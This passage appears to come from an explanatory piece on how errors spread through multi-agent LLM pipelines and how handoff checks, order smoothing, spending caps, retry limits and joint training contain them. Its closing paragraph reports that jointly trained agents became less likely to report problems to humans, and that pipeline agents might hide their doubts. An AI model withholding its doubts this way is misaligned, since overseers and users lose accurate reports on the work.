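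A handoff check tests an agent's output before the next agent uses it. *The Hallucination Snowball* tried this in its financial pipeline after inserting 346 wrong figures into the researcher agent's output. The pipeline ran without checks, with a check of the final report, and with a check after each of the first three agents. The check was a simple program that compared the figures with reference values and allowed a difference of up to 2%. At the handoffs, it marked each wrong figure and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one.

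| | No check | Final check only | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any inserted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at the handoffs clearly worked. But comparing them with the final check is unfair, because that check only recorded errors and no agent could correct them afterwards. The first two columns show two runs of the same pipeline, so the 2.3-point difference between them is chance.

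The difference in quality between those columns is chance too. The paper reports that checking at the handoffs lowered quality by 0.51 points, but this compares it with the higher-scoring of two runs of identical pipelines. Compared with the lower-scoring run, the drop is 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.28-point difference between those two runs.

The paper's own results contradict its claim that a final check comes too late because almost 90% of the errors can no longer be caught by then. A similar program found 67.1% of the inserted errors in the final reports of another version of the pipeline. If a final check could send the report back for correction, it might remove many of them. Early checks would probably keep some advantage, since correcting Boeing's costs in the final report doesn't correct what the analyst and the writer concluded from them. We can't tell from the experiment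 how large this advantage is.

The program's reliance on reference values is a more serious limitation, because someone who already had the correct figures would have little need for a researcher. Without those values, a check would have to find the right passage in a company's filing and could misread it. It would therefore miss more errors and raise more false alarms than this program, which wrongly rejected a figure only once in 266 interventions.

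### What the escape probabilities mean

The paper reports that 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors escaped the three checks, respectively. It multiplies these shares to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive all three, but 16.2% did. Multiplying is only correct if each later check is as likely to catch an error that earlier checks missed as it is to catch any other.

The first of the three checks found 261 of the 346 errors, and the other two caught only five of the remaining 85. This is to be expected, because all three ran the same program against the same reference values. If the program fails to recognise a figure because of the way an agent wrote it, it will often fail again at the next handoff. A second check adds more if it works differently from the first, for example by recalculating the growth rates.

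The escape probabilities also rise less steeply if we count only the errors still in the text. The first check found about 78% of those and the second about 74%. The third check, which came after the writer had turned the figures into prose, found 43%.

Since the first check found nearly everything that all three found, the paper advises spending money there first. That is reasonable if agents obey the check, but they often didn't. After the first check, 243 of the wrong figures (70.2%) were still in the analyst's output. The check had marked 261, so even if all 103 that disappeared were marked, the analyst kept at least 158 marked figures, some perhaps next to the correction. The second check marked many of these again, and only 24.6% were left in the writer's output. The repeated warning may therefore have helped more than the five additional errors suggest. No version of the pipeline had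 only the first check, so the value of the others remains unknown.

For 87 of the 266 errors that the checks found, the wrong figure was removed but the report had a gap where the right one belonged. These gaps may partly explain the lower quality rating, because the rating measured only a report's internal consistency, and a complete report with false figures can score well on that. The paper proposes putting the correct value into the next agent's material instead of attaching a note. It leaves open whether structured handoffs, which keep figures out of prose, would prevent as many errors as the checks.

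### When an independent source is worth more

A reviewer who opens the researcher's source can catch a copying mistake, but not a mistake in the source. Suppose 5% of the figures in a typical source are wrong and an agent miscopies 2% of what it reads. The researcher's figure is then wrong 6.9% of the time. If all these mistakes are independent, this is how often each outcome occurs, as a share of all figures:

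| What the reviewer reads | Wrong figure goes unnoticed | Reviewer and researcher disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the draft | 6.9% | never |
| The researcher's source | 4.8% | 4% |
| An independent source of the same quality | at most 0.5% | 13% |

Checking against an independent source catches almost every error, but it also produces three times as many disagreements, each of which someone has to settle. If sources were wrong only 0.1% of the time, rereading the same source would leave about 0.1% of all figures wrong and unnoticed, and a second source would hardly be worth finding. A company's official filing is closer to that error rate, but a news article about the company may not be.

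Sharing a bad source with every agent is worse than leaving it with one. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with inserted errors, accuracy fell much further when all agents read the same false statement. An error that one agent saves in a shared store can also affect later tasks, because it reaches every agent that reads the store afterwards. *The Hallucination Snowball* therefore recommends checking statements before an agent saves them.

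Provenance also helps an agent tell whether two sources are independent. Two newspaper articles that repeat a figure from the same press release count as one source, but an agent can only know this if the notes record where the articles got the figure. Two agents may not be independent either, for example if they run on the same model and misread a confusing table in the same way.

A reviewer may also adopt the draft's answer despite having better evidence, as some agents did in the experiments on factual errors. To guard against this, it could look up the figure before seeing the draft, much as Cognition's reviewer works without the coding agent's history. Precise instructions also help. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. For the bus report, the city could require the reviewer to compare both ridership figures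 with the annual reports, and to look for a second source only for those two figures, since the growth rate, the forecast and the recommendation to buy buses all depend on them.

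## Spending limits, smoother orders and joint training

Besides giving later agents better sources, the city could change the analyst's formula in the bus pipeline so that it magnifies errors less. If the analyst assumes that only half of this year's growth will continue, the correct figures give a forecast of 43.05 million trips, and the researcher's wrong figure gives 59.8 million. The researcher's error of 10 million trips then grows to 16.75 million instead of 23.5 million, so the gain falls from 2.35 to about 1.7. But the forecast will be about a million trips too low if ridership keeps growing at 5%.

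Companies can make a similar tradeoff when they place orders. A stage that reacts less strongly passes on less noise but takes longer to respond to real changes.

### Closing part of the gap

The order-up-to policy refills the whole gap between stock and target every week. Under fractional correction, a company refills only a share a of it:

order = expected demand + a × (gap in stock + gap in supply line)

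This is Sterman's ordering rule for a player who counts the whole supply line. The shop sells four cases a week and waits three weeks for deliveries, but one week customers buy 12. If it corrects the whole gap at once, it orders 12 cases that week and four a week after that, and its stock is back at 12 cases in week 4. If it corrects half the gap each week, it orders 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 cases. Its largest order is smaller, but its stock recovers more slowly, reaching only eight cases in week 4 and 11 in week 6.

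If demand varies at random around a known average, the gap follows a simple rule:

next gap = (1 − a) × current gap + surprise in demand

The variance of the gap then settles at 1/(a(2 − a)) times that of demand. The part of the order that varies is a times the gap, so the bullwhip ratio is a²/(a(2 − a)), or a/(2 − a). Disney, Farasyn and colleagues (2006), in *Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service*, also calculated what smoother orders cost in stock. In their example, demand averages 500 units with a standard deviation of 100, and the company wants to fill 99.5% of it from stock:

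| Share of gap corrected each period | Order variance relative to demand | Stock variance relative to demand | Target stock, units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167% | 5 | 3.8 | 359 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 316 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 3.33 | 332 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 4.29 | 387 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 7.26 | 531 |

Correcting half the gap removes two thirds of the order variance but requires 5% more stock. Correcting only 10% of the gap requires 68% more stock. Overcorrecting makes both orders and stock less steady.

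A variant of the rule in *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) multiplies the entire order by *a*, including the part that replaces normal sales. With *a* at one half, the shop's stock would settle at eight cases instead of 12 unless the shop also raised its target.

Fractional correction also reduces the effect of an agent's own inconsistency. If an agent corrects half the gap and happens to order too much, it takes back only half of the excess the next week. Its random errors then add 1.33 times their own variance to its orders, compared with 2 times if it corrected the whole gap.

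None of the beer games with language models described so far imposed such a rule. It would help most with agents that overreact to low stock. It would help less with the agents in the typhoon experiment, because they already closed only a small share of the gap each day.

The printer company Lexmark introduced the rule in 2011, as Disney, Hoshiko and colleagues describe in *Removing bullwhip from Lexmark's toner operations*. The variance of production fell from 5.4 to 0.94 times that of demand, and the variance of stock fell from 27.3 to 2.15 times that of demand. Both could fall because the old planning system was so volatile that it made both production and stock erratic.

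The rule wasn't the only cause of the improvement, since Lexmark also changed its forecasts, and the plants that use the toner had started to send steadier orders a year earlier. The bullwhip effect also returned for a while in late 2012. The factory often didn't follow its production plan, so steadier planned orders didn't always lead to steadier production.

### Who pays for smoother orders

A retailer has little reason to smooth its orders, because it pays for the extra stock while its supplier gets the benefit. Suppose the company in the table is a retailer, and its wholesaler has the same lead time and a fixed target. If the retailer corrects half the gap instead of all of it, the variance of its stock rises from 3 to 3.33 times the variance of demand, while the variance of the wholesaler's stock falls from 3 to 1.83 times. The retailer then needs 5% more safety stock, and the wholesaler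 needs 22% less.

*Designing replenishment rules in a two-echelon supply chain* notes that retailers who want to minimise their own stock costs prefer to follow demand instead of smoothing it. Disney, Farasyn and colleagues found that, for some demand patterns, a company keeps its stock steadiest by overreacting to demand. They suggest that the supplier could compensate the retailer or deliver faster in return for steadier orders.

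Smoothing may also be unnecessary if the retailer announces its orders early. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) notes that when companies share planned orders, the supplier's costs depend on how uncertain later revisions are, not necessarily on how much the orders vary.

### A cap on total spending

A spending cap blocks only orders that exceed the remaining budget. Long and colleagues tested one in their 25-week beer game by limiting each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. With the untrained Qwen-3 4B model, the average cost fell by 22%, the coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 12%, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell by 45%.

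In the 20-week game, a budget lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It saved only 3% for the small Qwen model, which had the lowest costs to begin with.

Customers buy 184 cases over 25 weeks, so if a case costs one unit of money, each agent could order 368 in total. The cap would block orders only after an agent had used up most of its budget, so it wouldn't stop an agent from ordering 150 cases in a single week early on. But the prompt had a place for budget information, so it probably included the limit, which may have led the agents to order more carefully from the start. Counting the blocked orders would show whether the block or the more careful ordering had the larger effect.

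The experimenters also knew total demand in advance, which real companies don't. Suppose a company had expected customers to keep buying four cases a week and set the cap at 200 cases, twice the expected total. With the targets from the earlier four-week example, the retailer needs all 200, 184 for customers and 16 to refill its stock for the higher demand. Every other stage has to refill its own stock too, so the factory needs 248 cases, 48 more than the cap allows. As Long and colleagues point out, a loose cap gives little protection, and a tight one can prevent agents from responding to a real change in demand.

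### Training the four agents together

Long and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the game, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Copies of the model play all four roles in a group of games. The method then compares the costs that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same role's decision in the same week of the other games:

score of a decision = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

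The reward is the negative of the cost. If a wholesaler's costs from week 10 onwards were 200, 300 and 400 in three games, training makes its week 10 decision in the first game more likely and its week 10 decision in the third game less likely.

After training, the chain's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%, and the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week. The model had trained on random demand, so it hadn't just memorised the test's jump in demand from four cases to eight. Adding the spending cap brought little further improvement.

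Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, and this chain did worse than the untrained one. They conclude that agents need feedback from the whole system, but their comparison doesn't quite show this. They had tried several rewards for the shared model, including the chain's total cost, and got the best results, reported above, by judging each agent on its own future costs. Both kinds of training therefore rewarded agents for lowering their own costs. The difference was that the shared model learned from all four roles.

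With the same number of games, a model shared by all four stages learns from four times as many decisions as a model trained for a single stage. If the shared model learns to order more steadily, all four stages will order more steadily.

Separate agents instead have to adapt to neighbours that are themselves changing. Suppose the wholesaler learns to order extra because the distributor often runs out. These orders make the distributor run out more often, so the distributor learns to order extra from the factory. Each change lowers an agent's own costs as long as the others behave as before, but together the changes can bring back the bullwhip effect. Backlog costs twice as much as stock in this game, which makes extra orders seem worthwhile to each agent. Training four separate models on the total cost of the chain would show whether the problem came from using separate models or from training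 each one on its own costs.

The evidence comes from one model with four billion parameters, tested in a simulation with the same costs and delays as in its training. Training might help less with a larger model, or in a real chain where suppliers fail and lead times change. It is also unclear whether training a language model achieves more than a good formula. The best ordering rule in Sterman's simulations ran up a tenth of the costs of his human teams, while the trained agents' costs were about a seventh of the average for Long and colleagues' student teams over 25 weeks. The two games differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

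### Limits on retries

Agents in a pipeline can also overreact, for example by repeating a request when the answer is late. If each of four layers tries a request up to three times, a single task can cause 81 database queries. If only the layer closest to the database retries, the task causes at most three.

Waiting longer between attempts resembles fractional correction, because the agent responds more slowly to a failure. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, makes up to six attempts by default, with waits of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds between them, according to its *Retry Strategies* documentation. If a service fails for a minute, the fifth attempt arrives roughly when it comes back. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends randomising the waits (known as jitter) so that agents whose requests failed at the same time don't all retry at the same time.

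Waiting before retrying spreads out the attempts but doesn't reduce their number. In the earlier retry storm, 60 new requests a second grew to 180, and longer waits wouldn't have changed that. If a retry budget limited repeated requests to 10% of new ones, the service would receive at most 66 requests a second. It can process 100, so it would clear the backlog from a one-minute stall in about two minutes. AWS recommends retry budgets. It also advises that agents not retry requests that can never succeed, and that they turn to a fallback or a person when the budget runs out.

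tianpan.co cites a December 2025 study of ordinary web services that compared these measures. The error rate was 17% with growing waits alone and 6% with jitter added. It was 3% with a retry limit and a circuit breaker, which stops all requests for a while after too many failures. These figures are second-hand and don't come from AI agents, but the order of the results fits the arithmetic above.

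A low limit is often enough even for a long pipeline. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a chain of N steps in which each attempt fails with probability ρ and each step allows R attempts. It adds a probability α for failures that more attempts can't prevent, such as an error that the check misses. The chance that the chain fails is then at most

N × (ρ^R + α)

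With ρ = 20% and α = 0.01%, a chain of ten steps needs four attempts per step to keep this chance below 5%, and a chain of 100 steps needs five. If α is 0.1%, no number of attempts is enough for 100 steps, because the missed errors alone bring the bound to 10%.

The formula treats ρ as the same for every attempt, which is optimistic. Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that a failed attempt stays in the agent's context and makes the next one more likely to fail. The company Verdent reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model explains the difference if the chance of success falls to 11.3% after a failure.

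The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because Yang chose the 11.3% to match the one figure that the model then explains. Retries could also fail more often because tasks that an agent has already failed are harder than average. Yang reports a similar shortfall for another agent that started afresh on each attempt, which solved 49.5% of tasks in five attempts instead of the expected 86.7%. Clearing the context before a retry takes little effort and may still help. Whichever explanation is right, a third attempt is worth much less than the first, which supports a low limit.

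### Limits on delegation

Agents can also keep delegating without end. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent that passes its entire task to a subagent, which passes it to another, so the work never gets done. To prevent this, LCM requires a subagent that delegates further to state which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. The task therefore has to shrink at every level, so a fixed limit on the number of levels is unnecessary.

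The rule doesn't cover agents that split a task into parallel parts. If every agent splits its task five ways, three levels of delegation produce 125 agents at the bottom. The chain ends, but running that many agents can still be expensive, so a limit on total spending remains useful.

*SPOQ* (2026) describes a runaway agent that used about $15 worth of tokens before anyone noticed. The paper recommends a budget for each task, with a warning at 80%, a slowdown at 90% and a stop at 100%. A gradual limit gives the agent or a person time to react, whereas a hard cap may cut off a task that is almost finished.

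*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets separate budgets for retries, new plans, time and money. Failed recovery attempts also count against these budgets because they have already used resources. When a budget runs out, the system can stop, ask for help or deliver a partial result. It has to report which of these it did to the next agent, which may otherwise treat a missing search result as evidence that there was nothing to find.

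### Training a pipeline on its final result

GRPO can also train pipelines that pass text. Every agent gets the reward, but only if the bus report is right. This encourages agents to help one another, but the writer also loses the reward when the researcher gets a digit wrong. Over many runs, good writing should still earn more reward than bad writing, though learning this takes more runs than it would with direct feedback.

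The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a pipeline in which one agent rewrites a search query, another ranks the results and a third answers the question. On three sets of questions, training all three agents on the final answer worked better than training single agents.

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) jointly trained small Qwen3 models in three kinds of workflow on mathematics and programming, and every workflow improved. As a stricter comparison, they also trained a model to solve problems alone and then placed it in every role. It matched or beat the jointly trained agents in two of the three workflows. Much of the benefit of joint training may therefore come from making agents better at their own jobs rather than better at cooperating.

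The exception was a loop in which an evaluator checks a generator's answer and can send it back. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and separate training weights for each role, accuracy in mathematics rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a single trained agent. The evaluator learned to send back answers that the length limit had cut off, and the generator learned to finish them. For the two larger models, giving a single agent a higher length limit closed most of the gap. Zeng and colleagues ran each condition only once, and their agents used no tools.

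In these experiments, separate weights for each role usually worked better than shared ones, the reverse of the beer game result. However, every role received the same final reward, whereas the beer game's separate models each learned only from their own costs. This suggests that separate models can learn to work together if they share an objective, although these tasks are very different from the beer game. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a weighted team reward to each agent's own.

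Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained larger groups of up to nine agents sharing one model and one reward. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%, which could help agents catch errors before passing them on. A single agent given as many tokens as the group achieved about four fifths of the group's advantage over an ordinary single agent, but took about three times as long.

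Training on a shared result can also weaken behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. In tests throughout training, almost all the Avalon-M1 agents refused to take harmful actions, but they became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting problems, though they didn't test this explanation. Agents in a pipeline could similarly learn to deliver finished reports without telling the user about their doubts.
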